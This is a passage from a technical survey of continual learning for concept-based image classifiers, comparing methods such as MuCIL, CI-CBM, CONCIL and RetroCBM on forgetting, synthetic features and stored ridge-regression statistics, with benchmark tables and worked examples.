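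On CUB, the image regions that matched old prototypes overlapped by 73% with the regions that had matched them before, compared with 15% for plain fine-tuning, so the explanations stayed fairly stable. Accuracy was less stable, with average incremental accuracy falling from 35.0% with four stages to 9.9% with 20. Telling the model which stage a photograph came from raised these figures to 65.4% and 49.7%. Without this information, even joint training on all 20 groups reached only 14.8%, so much of the difficulty probably lies in comparing scores from separate sets of prototypes.

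*Concept-Driven Continual Learning* (Yang, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) introduced IN2, a concept bottleneck model that freezes the mappings from images to old concepts and limits changes to the classifier. The paper reports up to 9.1% less forgetting than existing methods. IN2 did much worse in *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on CIFAR-100 in ten stages and reported an average incremental accuracy of 27.5%. A model that got all the newest classes right and all the older ones wrong would average 29.3%, so IN2 seems to have retained very little in that test.

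In both methods, old classes also can't use attributes that arrive later. If ducks come in the first stage and "webbed feet" is added only in the third, with geese, ICICLE can't use anything learned from geese to recognise a duck, because each species uses only its own ten prototypes. IN2 doesn't connect later concepts to old classes either. In *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy. They refitted the classifier for old classes twice, once with only the concepts known when each class arrived and once with all concepts. Using all concepts raised accuracy on old classes by 7.4 points on CUB and 6.6 points on a dataset of aircraft models.

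### MuCIL

Agrawal and colleagues avoid this restriction by replaying stored photographs through a model that processes all concepts at once. Their method, MuCIL, handles a new stage as follows:

1. A pretrained text encoder turns the name of each concept into a vector, called its anchor. A pretrained image encoder turns the photograph into one vector per patch.
2. Two trainable transformer layers read the patch vectors and all the anchors as one sequence. They return a new vector for each concept, which combines the meaning of the concept with what the photograph shows.
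3. For each class, the model multiplies every concept vector with the vector of the class name (a dot product) and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the answer.
4. A small layer, shared by all concepts, reads each concept vector and predicts whether the concept is present.

New concepts and classes only lengthen the lists of concepts and classes, so the model needs no new weights. When the model replays an old photograph of a duck, it processes the photograph together with every concept known by then. Training can therefore connect ducks with webbed feet, even though that concept was introduced later, with geese.

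The loss has three parts. The first is the usual loss on the class label. The second, with a weight of 5, trains the predictions of which concepts are present. Most concepts are absent from any given photograph, so mistakes on present concepts count more. If 30 of 300 concepts are present, each of those gets a weight of 0.9 and each of the other 270 gets 0.1, so each group's weights total 27. The third, with a weight of 10, requires a single linear map to turn every concept vector back into its anchor, so that the vector for "webbed feet" keeps its meaning.

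Human annotators provide the concepts for CUB, and a language model generates them for CIFAR-100 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Every photograph of a class gets the same concept labels, even when a labeled feature isn't visible, such as the feet of a swimming duck.

The next table gives final accuracy, in percent, after ten stages of ordinary replay with different buffer sizes. The concept bottleneck model grows both its concept layer and its classifier as new material arrives. Its figures are for the version that trains the two layers together.

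| Model and dataset | 500 stored images | 2,000 | 5,000 | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model, CUB | 22 | 46 | 51 | 72 |
| MuCIL, CUB | 76 | 81 | 82 | 84 |
| Concept bottleneck model, CIFAR-100 | 15 | 34 | 45 | 79 |
| MuCIL, CIFAR-100 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 86 |

With 500 stored images (two or three per species), MuCIL came within eight points of the accuracy it reached when trained on all the CUB data at once. Its accuracy on each CUB stage fell by an average of 14 points between learning that stage and the end of training, while the bottleneck model's fell by 50. A buffer of 5,000 images hardly tests memory on CUB, since it holds most of the roughly 6,000 training photographs.

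The comparison changes the whole architecture, so it doesn't show which part of MuCIL helps. Replay was clearly necessary, though. A-GEM, a faster variant of gradient episodic memory, uses stored images only to block harmful weight changes. When Agrawal and colleagues trained MuCIL this way with 500 stored images and ten stages, it reached 15% on CUB. CUB is a weak test of learning new concepts, because the species in the first stage already cover all the annotated attributes. Only the other two datasets add concepts in later stages.

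### Replaying concept labels

MuCIL's buffer stores each image with its class label and concept labels. This resembles concept rehearsal in COOL, except that COOL stores the model's own earlier predictions instead of annotations. Using annotations lets MuCIL correct old mistakes as well as prevent new ones.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the concept labels matter by replaying the images with class labels alone. They then trained a separate linear classifier on the model's concept predictions to measure how much information about the classes those predictions still contained. Both accuracies in the table are percentages.

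| Dataset | Model, concept labels replayed | Model, class labels only | Classifier on concept predictions, concept labels replayed | Classifier on concept predictions, class labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 81.4 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 76.5 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 79.7 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 59.0 |

Without concept labels in the buffer, the model recognised birds almost as well, but its concept predictions became nearly useless for telling species apart. DER++ showed the same gap between label and concept performance on MNAdd-Shortcut.

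MuCIL does not use its concept predictions to choose a class, so it can stay accurate even when they are poor. It computes the class score from the concept vectors, each of which has 768 numbers and can carry much more information about the photograph than whether one attribute is present. With both concept-related parts of the loss turned off, MuCIL still reached 80% accuracy on CUB, and no setting of their weights raised it above 83%. Correcting "no webbed feet" to "webbed feet" would not change MuCIL's answer. Agrawal and colleagues used the separate linear classifier when they tested such corrections.

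They also introduced a measure called concept-class relationship forgetting. They train a linear classifier on the concept predictions for the classes of one stage, right after that stage and again after later ones, and record the drop in accuracy. With five stages and 2,000 stored images, the drop on the ImageNet classes was 1.7 points for MuCIL and 14.5 points for the bottleneck model. Despite its name, the measure tests only the concept predictors, because fitting a new classifier each time hides whether the model's own classifier has forgotten which concepts belong to which class.

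### CI-CBM

CI-CBM stores no images. It represents old classes with synthetic feature vectors, which are the lists of numbers that a pretrained network would compute from a photograph. Making them takes one subtraction and one addition, so the method needs no generative model, unlike replay of generated images. Javadi and colleagues freeze the pretrained network and handle each new stage in six steps:

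1. They ask a language model, GPT-3, for the most important features of each new class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They drop suggestions that are too long, too close to a class name or nearly identical to an existing concept.
2. SigLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well a picture matches a text, rates every new photograph against every concept. These ratings replace human annotations.
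3. The concept layer trains to reproduce SigLIP's ratings on the new photographs. A distillation term also keeps its scores for old concepts close to those it gave the same photographs before the stage began.
4. For each new class, the method stores the average of its feature vectors.
5. For each old class, it finds the new class with the most similar average. It then shifts the feature vectors of that new class so that they centre on the old class:
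   synthetic vector = new vector − average of the new class + average of the old class
6. It passes the synthetic vectors through the current concept layer and trains the classifier on the resulting concept scores, together with the real ones for the new classes.

Suppose each image has two features, which average (4, 1) for geese, and the stored average for ducks is (2, 3). Subtracting the goose average from a goose photograph with features (5, 0.5) and adding the duck average gives a synthetic duck with features (3, 2.5). If the concept layer computes "webbed feet" as 0.5 times the first feature plus 0.2 times the second, the synthetic duck scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The classifier can now learn how much webbed feet should count for ducks, although the concept arrived after the duck photographs were gone.

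The average of the synthetic duck vectors equals the stored duck average, and the concept layer is linear, so their average score for any concept is exactly the average that the current layer would give the real duck photographs. The method borrows only the spread of the vectors around the stored average.

Generating synthetic features with another class's standard deviation does limited harm in a simple case. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for ducks, with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 for geese, with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary between them is at 2.34. Synthetic ducks with the geese's standard deviation would move the boundary to 2, halfway between the averages. The share of ducks mistaken for geese would then rise by about 4 percentage points, and the share of geese mistaken for ducks would fall by about 3.

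With 512 numbers per vector, the averages for all 200 bird species take up only about 0.4 MB, while 500 uncompressed photographs at a standard input size would take up about 75 MB.

### Accuracy and concept quality in CI-CBM

Javadi and colleagues divided the classes evenly among the stages and used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average incremental accuracy, in percent. The last row is for CI-CBM's architecture trained with all past images available.

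| Method | CUB, 4 stages | 10 | 20 | CIFAR-100, 5 stages | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICICLE | 35.0 | 18.5 | 9.9 | – | – | – |
| IN2 | 30.5 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 41.9 | 27.5 | 17.3 |
| CI-CBM | 62.2 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| All past images kept | 67.7 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 73.4 |

CI-CBM stayed within six points of the version that kept everything. These figures can't be compared with MuCIL's because MuCIL's are final accuracies and the two methods start from different pretrained networks.

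Nearly all of CI-CBM's advantage came from the synthetic vectors. Without them, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ten stages fell from 68.8% to 26.3%, because training pushed the weights of the old classes to zero and the model stopped predicting them. Removing only the distillation of old concepts lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

Distillation mattered far more for the concepts than for classification accuracy. Javadi and colleagues compared each concept unit's responses to the test images with the ratings that CLIP, another picture-and-text model, gave for every concept. They then checked whether the unit's intended concept was among the five best matches. On 100 ImageNet classes in 20 stages, it was for 57.7% of the units with distillation and 23.6% without it. Classification accuracy was 66.9% with distillation and 66.1% without it. The network for this test had trained only on the classes of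 the first stage, so it had no outside pretraining to keep its features stable.

Accuracy is a poor measure of concept quality in other ways too. When Javadi and colleagues randomly removed three quarters of the concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 3.3 points. The source of the concepts matters more when the classes are hard to tell apart. Taking concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, instead of GPT-3 lowered accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-100 learned in ten stages, but lowered it from 65.3% to 24.3% on CUB.

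Two alternatives to the synthetic vectors did worse than CI-CBM, which reached 67.8% on CIFAR-100 with 20 stages. Freezing the classifier's weights for old classes gave 42.6%, and shifting concept scores instead of features gave 27.2%. Stored averages of concept scores work poorly because the concept layer changes at every stage, and an old class has no stored score for concepts added later. The frozen network's features don't change.

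### CLG-CBM

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) published a similar method, CLG-CBM, a year earlier in *Language Guided Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Continual Learning*. A frozen CLIP network provides the features and rates the concepts, which come from ChatGPT. To choose a new class to stand in for an old one, CLG-CBM compares CLIP's vector for the old class's name with the average image features of each new class. For "mallard", it would look for the new class of bird whose photographs best match the word.

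The shift is the same as in CI-CBM, where the synthetic vectors train only the classifier. Here they also help train the concept layer, through the loss on the class labels. Old classes therefore have some influence over new concepts, though a label such as "duck" isn't enough to tell whether a particular synthetic vector should count as having webbed feet.

CLG-CBM had an average incremental accuracy of 85.4% on CUB in 20 stages of ten species, compared with 83.9% for the best of eight methods that don't use concepts. All of them used CLIP features and no stored images. Yu and colleagues also compared CLG-CBM with ICICLE, using the same smaller CLIP network for both. CLG-CBM averaged 69.7% on CUB in ten stages, and ICICLE averaged 20.9%.

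CI-CBM later scored 88.2% on CUB in 20 stages, but it used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K instead of CLIP, so the difference may come from the network. With such strong features, SimpleCIL's plain class averages do nearly as well. When Javadi and colleagues compared the two on CUB in ten stages, SimpleCIL scored 87.1% and CI-CBM 88.0%. In this setting, the concept models mainly offer an explanation of each answer, with little loss of accuracy.

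Those explanations are imperfect, partly because ChatGPT sometimes suggests concepts that a photograph cannot show, as Yu and colleagues note. One of the seven concepts that counted most for gazania, a flower, was that it "fits comfortably within the palm of an adult hand". A short list of reasons can also leave out most of the score. For one photograph of a phoebe, a small bird, the seven largest contributions added up to less than the other 1,993 combined. For gazania, the most important positive concepts from the first stage still ranked high after the last, but this is one example, not a measurement of concept quality.

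### What synthetic features miss

CI-CBM uses synthetic vectors to train the classifier on how ducks would score for webbed feet, but these vectors don't help the concept layer learn what webbed feet look like. That layer learns a new concept only from the current stage's photographs. If geese are the only birds with webbed feet in that stage, the layer may instead learn to detect another feature geese share, such as a long neck, and then give ducks a low score for webbed feet.

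Ji and colleagues found that this loss is large. Across three datasets, an average of 35.7% of the images that best matched concepts introduced later came from old classes, and the learner had already discarded those images. For each late concept on CUB, they used a picture-and-text model to select the 10% of old-class test images that matched it best, then measured what share of these the concept layer also ranked in its top 10%. CI-CBM recovered 23.0%, compared with 48.5% for a model trained on all past images and 10% expected by chance.

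The borrowed spread also works less well when each stage brings few classes. If only one new class arrives, every old class borrows its spread, so the synthetic features for apples and motorbikes form clouds of the same shape. Javadi and colleagues tested this case by training a network on the first 40 classes of CIFAR-100, then adding the other 60 one at a time. CI-CBM averaged 55.9%, about six points below the model that kept all past images. The gap was three points when the network began with 50 classes and the rest came in ten stages of five. Javadi and colleagues suggest that more realistic synthetic data would reduce the overlap between old and new classes.

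The frozen network also limits the method, because the stored averages are valid only while the features stay the same. In the same ten-stage test, CI-CBM reached 60.5%, the version that kept every image reached 63.5%, and the best method without concepts reached 68.2%. Better synthetic vectors could therefore close only about three points of the roughly eight-point gap, and the rest comes from the bottleneck and the frozen features.

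## Image classifiers with a growing list of concepts: storing statistics instead of examples

CI-CBM stores averages that show where each old class lies among the features, but it has to estimate the class's spread from new photographs. It also can't learn what a concept added late looks like in old photographs. A learner can avoid both problems if its encoder (the network that turns a photograph into features) stays frozen and the layers above it are linear. It can then store a few tables of sums in place of all the past photographs, without any loss.

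### Updating a fit from two sums

Ridge regression chooses the weights *W* that minimise the squared difference between the model's scores and the correct answers, plus *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. A formula gives the best weights directly, without gradual training:

*W* = (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹*M*

To calculate *G*, the learner multiplies every pair of features in each image and adds up the results over all images. To calculate *M*, it multiplies each feature by each correct answer and adds those up. *I* is the identity matrix. The images affect the weights only through *G* and *M*, so when new images arrive, the learner adds their products to these two tables and applies the formula again. This gives the same weights as training on all the images at once.

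This solves the two-weight model, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2 in the first task and (1, 0) should give 0 in the second. Gradient descent on one task after the other ended at *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and got the first task wrong. The table shows ridge regression with a very small *λ*.

| | *G* | *M* | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 |
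| After task 2 | rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) | *a* = 0, *b* = 2 |

The second row requires 2*a* + *b* = 2 and *a* + *b* = 2. The only solution is *a* = 0, *b* = 2, which is right on both tasks even though the learner never used the first example again.

The sums are also the same whatever order the images arrive in, as McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RanPAC*. *G* records which features tend to occur together, so the classifier doesn't count the same evidence twice. In the *RanPAC* tests, adding *G* to a classifier that compared photographs only with class averages raised accuracy from 37.7% to 62.2% on a dataset of car models, but only from 85.1% to 86.8% on CUB. Both versions used the same frozen features.

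A linear fit can only add up the evidence from separate features. RanPAC therefore multiplies the features by a large random matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, which produces 10,000 new features that combine the old ones. The random matrix never changes, so this step causes no forgetting. With this expansion and some adaptation of the network on the first task, accuracy rose to 77.5% on the cars and 90.3% on CUB.

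### Absolute memorization

In *ACIL*, Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022) brought exact updating to class-incremental learning and called the result "absolute memorization". They trained a network on half of the classes, froze its encoder and added the remaining classes in stages. On CIFAR-100, average incremental accuracy was 66.3% with five stages and 66.0% with 50, while the accuracy of PODNet, which stored 20 images per class, fell from 64.8% to 58.0%.

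Even so, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell by about 9 points as the others arrived. Zhuang and colleagues explain that any classifier does worse on old classes when it has more classes to choose from, even if it trains on everything at once. Absolute memorization therefore means only that the last layer matches one trained on all the data, and accuracy on old classes can still fall. They also acknowledge that the frozen encoder becomes somewhat obsolete for new classes.

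The tables can contain more numbers than a set of stored images. ACIL expanded the CIFAR-100 features to 8,000, so its main table has 64 million numbers, while 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images contain 6.1 million pixel values. On ImageNet, with 15,000 expanded features, the table has 225 million numbers, but 20 images for each of the 1,000 classes would contain about 3 billion pixel values.

### CONCIL

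Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, applied the same mathematics to concept bottleneck models. Their method, CONCIL, fits the concept layer and the classifier by ridge regression while the lists of concepts and classes both grow. Every photograph needs concept labels. The procedure is as follows:

1. In the first stage, train a pretrained encoder, the concept layer and the classifier together in the usual way. Then freeze the encoder.
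2. Expand the encoder's features to 25,000 with a random matrix.
3. Fit the concept layer from the expanded features to the concept labels. Each new concept adds a column of weights.
4. Expand the predicted concepts to 25,000 numbers with a second random matrix.
5. Fit the classifier from these numbers to the class labels. Each new class adds a column of weights.
6. Discard the photographs and keep the weights, plus one table for each of the two fits.

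Each table is the inverse of *G* + *λI*. CONCIL updates it using the new images, without recalculating it from the beginning. With a single feature, the table is one number. If that number is 1/4 and a new image has a feature value of 1, the updated number is 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5.

Lai and colleagues tested CONCIL on CUB and on Animals with Attributes, a set of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The first stage contained half the classes and half the concepts. With nine stages, class accuracy on CUB was 60.4%, compared with 15.1% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model with no protection against forgetting. On Animals with Attributes, it was 85.5%, compared with 17.9%. The differences are large, but Lai and colleagues did not compare CONCIL with any other method designed to prevent forgetting.

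Concept accuracy on CUB averaged 82.1%, compared with 69.0% for the unprotected model. These figures are hard to judge because most attributes are absent from any given photograph. If one attribute in ten is present, a layer that always predicts "absent" would be 90% accurate.

### What CONCIL's guarantee covers

Lai and colleagues claim that CONCIL achieves "absolute knowledge memory", meaning that it behaves as if it had trained on all past and current data together. This guarantee applies at most to the two layers above the encoder, because the encoder stops learning after the first stage.

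When a stage has no labels for a concept, CONCIL fills in zeros. The concept layer therefore matches one trained on all the photographs at once, with every old photograph marked as lacking every concept introduced later. Suppose the model learns from ducks first, then from an equal number of geese, and the concept "webbed feet" is added only with the geese. Suppose also that one feature detects webbing and equals 1 for every bird of both kinds. The ducks are labeled 0 for webbed feet and the geese 1, so the fitted weight is 0.5, and both kinds of bird score 0.5. Correct labels would give a weight of 1, so the error comes from the ducks' wrong labels and not from forgetting.

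The classifier is also guaranteed to match one trained on all the data only if that training used outdated concept scores. Its table contains the scores that each photograph received when its stage was current. Later stages change the concept layer, so the same photographs would now receive different scores, but the table still describes the old ones.

These gaps may explain why CONCIL got worse when the same classes arrived in more stages. Ji and colleagues ran it on CUB with the species divided evenly, and its average incremental accuracy fell from 55.2% with four stages to 48.5% with 20. Part of the drop may come from the encoder, since the first stage has 50 species to train on when there are four stages but only ten when there are 20.

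### Scoring photographs that are gone

RetroCBM, a method by Ji and colleagues, solves the duck problem without filling in zeros. Before discarding the duck photographs, it stores the statistics it will need to learn what they show about any concept someone names later.

Two frozen networks process each photograph. A small one, ResNet-18, produces the features *z*, which the model also uses at test time. SigLIP, the picture-and-text model that rated concepts for CI-CBM, produces an image embedding *u*, a list of numbers that describes the photograph. SigLIP also turns a phrase such as "webbed feet" into a text embedding *e*. It scores how well the phrase matches the photograph by taking the dot product *u*·*e*.

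To fit a predictor for webbed feet, ridge regression needs *G*, which doesn't depend on any concept, and the sum of *z* × (*u*·*e*) over all photographs. The text embedding *e* is the same for every photograph, so it can be taken out of the sum:

sum of *z*(*u*·*e*) = (sum of *zu*ᵀ) *e*

Here *zu*ᵀ is the table of products of each number in *z* with each number in *u*. The learner can add up these tables while it has the photographs, then multiply the total by *e* whenever the concept arrives.

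Suppose there are two photographs and the concept has *e* = (1, 0).

| | *z* | *u* | Score *u*·*e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Photograph 2 | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |

A learner that still has the photographs calculates 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8). One that has kept only the total table, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), gets the same result by multiplying the table by *e*, which picks out the first column. For another concept, with *e* = (0, 1), both methods give (0.8, 0.6). In this example *G* is the identity matrix, so with a very small *λ* the weights for the first concept are (0.6, 0.8). The predictor gives the photographs 0.6 and 0.8, the same scores as SigLIP.

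This works only because SigLIP's score is a dot product. Human labels don't have that form, so if people supplied the concept labels, someone would have to look at the duck images again.

RetroCBM stores averages instead of sums, so every class has equal weight no matter how many photographs the class has. When the number of classes grows from 20 to 40, it halves the values in its stored tables and adds half of the average for the new classes. The size of these tables doesn't depend on the number of photographs. RetroCBM also keeps two average vectors and a count for each class. With 512 features and SigLIP embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the stored statistics for CUB total about 2 million numbers, or less than 10 MB.

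Other methods store far more statistics. TUNA's adapters take up only about 12 MB, but *One Adapter, One Pass* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) puts TUNA's total storage on ImageNet-R at 462 MB, because TUNA keeps a separate feature covariance matrix for each of the 200 classes.

### Refitting the old classes

Once the concept layer can detect webbed feet, the classifier has to learn how much they should count for ducks. RetroCBM trains the classifier on squared error. Over all past photographs, this loss depends on the concept layer only through each class's average concept scores and the average product of every pair of concept scores.

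The learner can calculate both from the stored statistics because the concept layer is linear. Applying the layer to the average duck features gives the average duck scores, as in CI-CBM. Multiplying *G* by the concept weights on both sides gives the products. In the example with two photographs, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and their squares add up to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Multiplying the stored *G* by the weights (0.6, 0.8) on both sides gives the same total.

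CI-CBM trains its classifier on individual feature vectors, so it has to borrow the spread of the old classes from new ones. RetroCBM trains with squared error, which requires only the spread over all classes together, and it has stored that exactly. RetroCBM's classifier has a penalty that limits each class to a small number of concepts. No formula gives the best weights under this penalty, so RetroCBM searches for them step by step, but the loss it minimises is exactly the one it would calculate from all the past photographs.

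The classifier could still rely on errors in the concept layer. Suppose SigLIP scores webbed feet equally for ducks and geese, but the concept layer consistently scores ducks lower. The classifier could use that error to tell the two apart, and its explanation would wrongly give webbed feet as a reason for answering "goose".

RetroCBM therefore calculates how much one class's lead over another changes when the predicted concept scores replace SigLIP's, and penalises large changes between similar classes. A weak penalty reduced how often similar classes swapped places, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CUB, a penalty 100 times stronger roughly halved the number of swaps compared with no penalty, but lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

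### Six datasets

Ji and colleagues compared the methods on the same five random class orders. The table gives average incremental accuracy, in percent, over ten stages, or five for CIFAR-10. Aircraft contains photographs of aircraft models, and Places365 contains scenes such as beaches and kitchens. CONCIL could run only on CUB, because the other datasets lack concept labels for each image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Aircraft | Places365 | ImageNet |
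|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2 | 46.7 | 28.0 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| ICICLE | 44.3 | 24.7 | 30.8 | 17.7 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| CONCIL | – | – | 51.7 | – | – | – |
| MuCIL, 500 stored images | 66.3 | 47.9 | 65.0 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| CI-CBM | 80.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 29.5 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
| RetroCBM | 89.6 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 39.8 |

The fairest comparison is between RetroCBM and CI-CBM, which used the same encoder, SigLIP model and concepts. RetroCBM was ahead on every dataset, by 5 to 22 points. MuCIL, which replays stored photographs, is at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where 500 stored images amount to one for every two classes.

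The 51.7% for CONCIL is well below the 61.3% that Javadi and colleagues list for it on CUB. They copied the higher figure from the CONCIL paper, where it is the average of results for two to nine stages, with half of the species in the first stage, rather than a result for ten equal stages.

RetroCBM's accuracy rose slightly when the same classes arrived in more stages, on CUB from 72.4% with four stages to 75.0% with 20. Some rise is likely for any method that forgets nothing, because with more stages the average includes more early tests with few classes to choose from.

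To check the mathematics, Ji and colleagues also fitted the layers on the individual features of all the training images from CUB, CIFAR-100 and Aircraft. The concept weights, concept scores and classifier loss matched those from the stored statistics to within about 10⁻¹², which is rounding error. For late concepts, RetroCBM also recovered as many of SigLIP's best old matches as the model trained on all past images did, and about twice as many as CI-CBM.

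In an ablation, Ji and colleagues froze the classifier's weights for old classes instead of refitting them, and accuracy on those classes was 8 to 19 points lower in the nine settings they tested. On CUB, refitting with both earlier and later concepts added 7.4 points over refitting with only the earlier ones.

But better memory can't explain all of RetroCBM's lead over CI-CBM. When Javadi and colleagues gave CI-CBM's architecture every past image, it averaged 33.3% on ImageNet and 72.6% on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. RetroCBM averaged 39.8% and 73.6% without any past images. The two papers' results for CI-CBM itself differ by at most 0.2 points on these datasets, so the comparison should be reasonable. Ridge regression and squared error probably suit these features better than CI-CBM's training method.

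### Concepts according to SigLIP and according to people

The concept targets come from SigLIP, so RetroCBM can learn SigLIP's mistakes too. Ji and colleagues checked the late concepts on CUB against human labels for colour attributes, using mean average precision. For each attribute, this measure ranks the photographs by predicted score. At each photograph that shows the attribute, it calculates the share of photographs ranked so far that show the attribute, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and a random one gives roughly the share of photographs with the attribute.

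RetroCBM scored 21.3%, and 18.5% without the statistics from old classes. The statistics helped, but agreement with people remained low. Ji and colleagues also tested whether the concept layer could tell which photographs of the same species show an attribute. It ranked a photograph with the attribute above one without it 53.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

A single concept can therefore help the model identify one bird and mislead it on another. "Yellow crown", added in the fourth stage, scored 2.97 for a photograph of a prothonotary warbler, which has a yellow crown. This added 0.63 to the score of the correct species and subtracted 1.19 from that of the hooded warbler, a lead of 1.82 points. For a photograph of a hooded warbler, the concept scored higher, 3.13, and gave the prothonotary warbler a lead of 1.92 points, and the model chose the wrong species. The male hooded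 warbler has a yellow face inside a black hood, so the layer may respond to yellow anywhere on the head.

Keeping every photograph wouldn't fix this, because a layer trained on all of them would have the same weights. That layer found only 48.5% of SigLIP's best old matches, which means that much of what SigLIP detects can't be recovered from ResNet-18's features by a linear layer.

SigLIP could also recognise webbed feet before the first stage, just as a frozen image generator could already draw the old classes. RetroCBM learns to estimate SigLIP's scores from the features of a smaller network, so its results are weak evidence about learning a concept that is new to every part of the system. If SigLIP scores a concept poorly, such as an unusual fault in a factory's own parts, the stored tables would preserve those poor scores.

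### If the encoder keeps learning

CONCIL freezes its encoder after the first stage, and RetroCBM never trains its encoder at all, so neither method forgets inside the encoder. If the encoder changed, the stored tables would describe features it no longer produces.

If the second feature in the two-weight model doubles after the first task, the old input's features change from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The stored sums were computed from (1, 1), so the learner still arrives at *a* = 0, *b* = 2, and the model now outputs 4 for the old input instead of 2. Given the change in features, the learner could correct the sums. Doubling the second feature turns the first task's *G* into the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and its *M* into (2, 4). Adding the second example then gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1, which is right for both inputs.

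In practice the learner has to estimate the change from the new images, because it can run only those through both the old and the new encoder. That would fail in this example. The second task's input is (1, 0), so its second feature is zero before and after the change, and the learner cannot detect the doubling.

Dopico-Castro and colleagues measured how much outdated sums reduce accuracy. They used a pretrained vision transformer with a small trainable adapter and fitted the classifier by ridge regression. Training the adapter throughout ten ImageNet-R tasks improved the features, but outdated sums lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, so the final accuracy was barely better than with an adapter frozen after the first task. Correcting the sums with an estimated linear change halved this loss. Over 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, the features changed too much for a linear correction, and correcting the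 sums lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Adding a distillation term that kept the features close to their earlier values solved the problem. The table shows final accuracy, in percent.

| Adapter | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 86.2 |
| Frozen after the first task | 79.3 | 90.2 |
| Trained on every task, with both corrections | 80.4 | 91.0 |

Most of the benefit came from adapting to the first task, and training on the later ones added only about one point. Freezing a strongly pretrained encoder early therefore loses little of that benefit.

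Freezing the encoder is a bigger problem when it starts from random weights. He, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction* that freezing severely limits what such a model can learn from later tasks, so they let the encoder keep training and correct the stored statistics afterwards. If the new images are of cats, a single correction for all classes could shift the statistics for dogs and planes in the same way, even though only those for dogs should move towards the cats. Their method therefore limits the correction for each class to the directions in which that class's own features vary. This requires a separate table for every class, like those that make TUNA's storage so large.

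The same kind of correction could be applied to RetroCBM's tables, but Ji and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout. When Javadi and colleagues trained an encoder only on the classes of the first stage and then froze it, comparing photographs with class averages worked noticeably better for those classes than for later ones. The gap appeared with both real and synthetic features, so it came from the encoder and not from how the method represents old classes.

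## What happens to concepts inside ordinary classifiers

An ordinary image classifier has no list of named concepts, so nobody can look up whether it still detects webbed feet after it has trained on trucks. If it starts to misclassify ducks, either the training on trucks may have erased the features that identified ducks, or those features may remain but the last layer no longer maps them to the right label. The network has to relearn erased features from old pictures, but if the features remain, a small correction might be enough.

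Filus, Faber and colleagues tried to determine, feature by feature, whether forgotten information is lost or hidden in *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), and concluded that much of what a network seems to forget is hidden. There is good evidence that someone with the old pictures can extract the information afterwards, but much weaker evidence that the network kept anything it learned from the old task.

### Training a new last layer

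Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, proposed measuring forgetting by the accuracy of the best linear classifier that can be trained on a network's features, rather than by the accuracy of the network's own answers. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, applied this kind of test to a ResNet-18 that learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks by plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. When they froze the network and trained only a new last layer on the first task's images, accuracy rose to 41.5%.

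They also trained linear classifiers on the output of each of the network's four blocks, before and after the nine later tasks. Accuracy on the first task's classes rose slightly for the first two blocks, stayed at about 60% for the third and fell from 61.6% to 46.8% for the fourth. An earlier study, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, had also found that the deeper layers are mostly responsible for forgetting, but described the change there as erasure.

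These figures overstate how much the network retained. The new last layer chooses among only ten classes, so guessing would give 10%, while the score of zero probably comes from an output layer that chose among all 100. The first block alone gave 66.9% accuracy, more than the whole network ever reached on that task, so much of this accuracy may come from general features that almost any training on photographs would produce.

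*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) finds that the loss in a network's features can be small in absolute terms, yet the features lose newly learned information as catastrophically as the output does. Suppose a linear classifier on the features gets 50% on a task's classes before the network trains on them, 60% just afterwards and 51% at the end. Accuracy falls by only nine points after the task is learned, but that is nine tenths of what the network gained from it.

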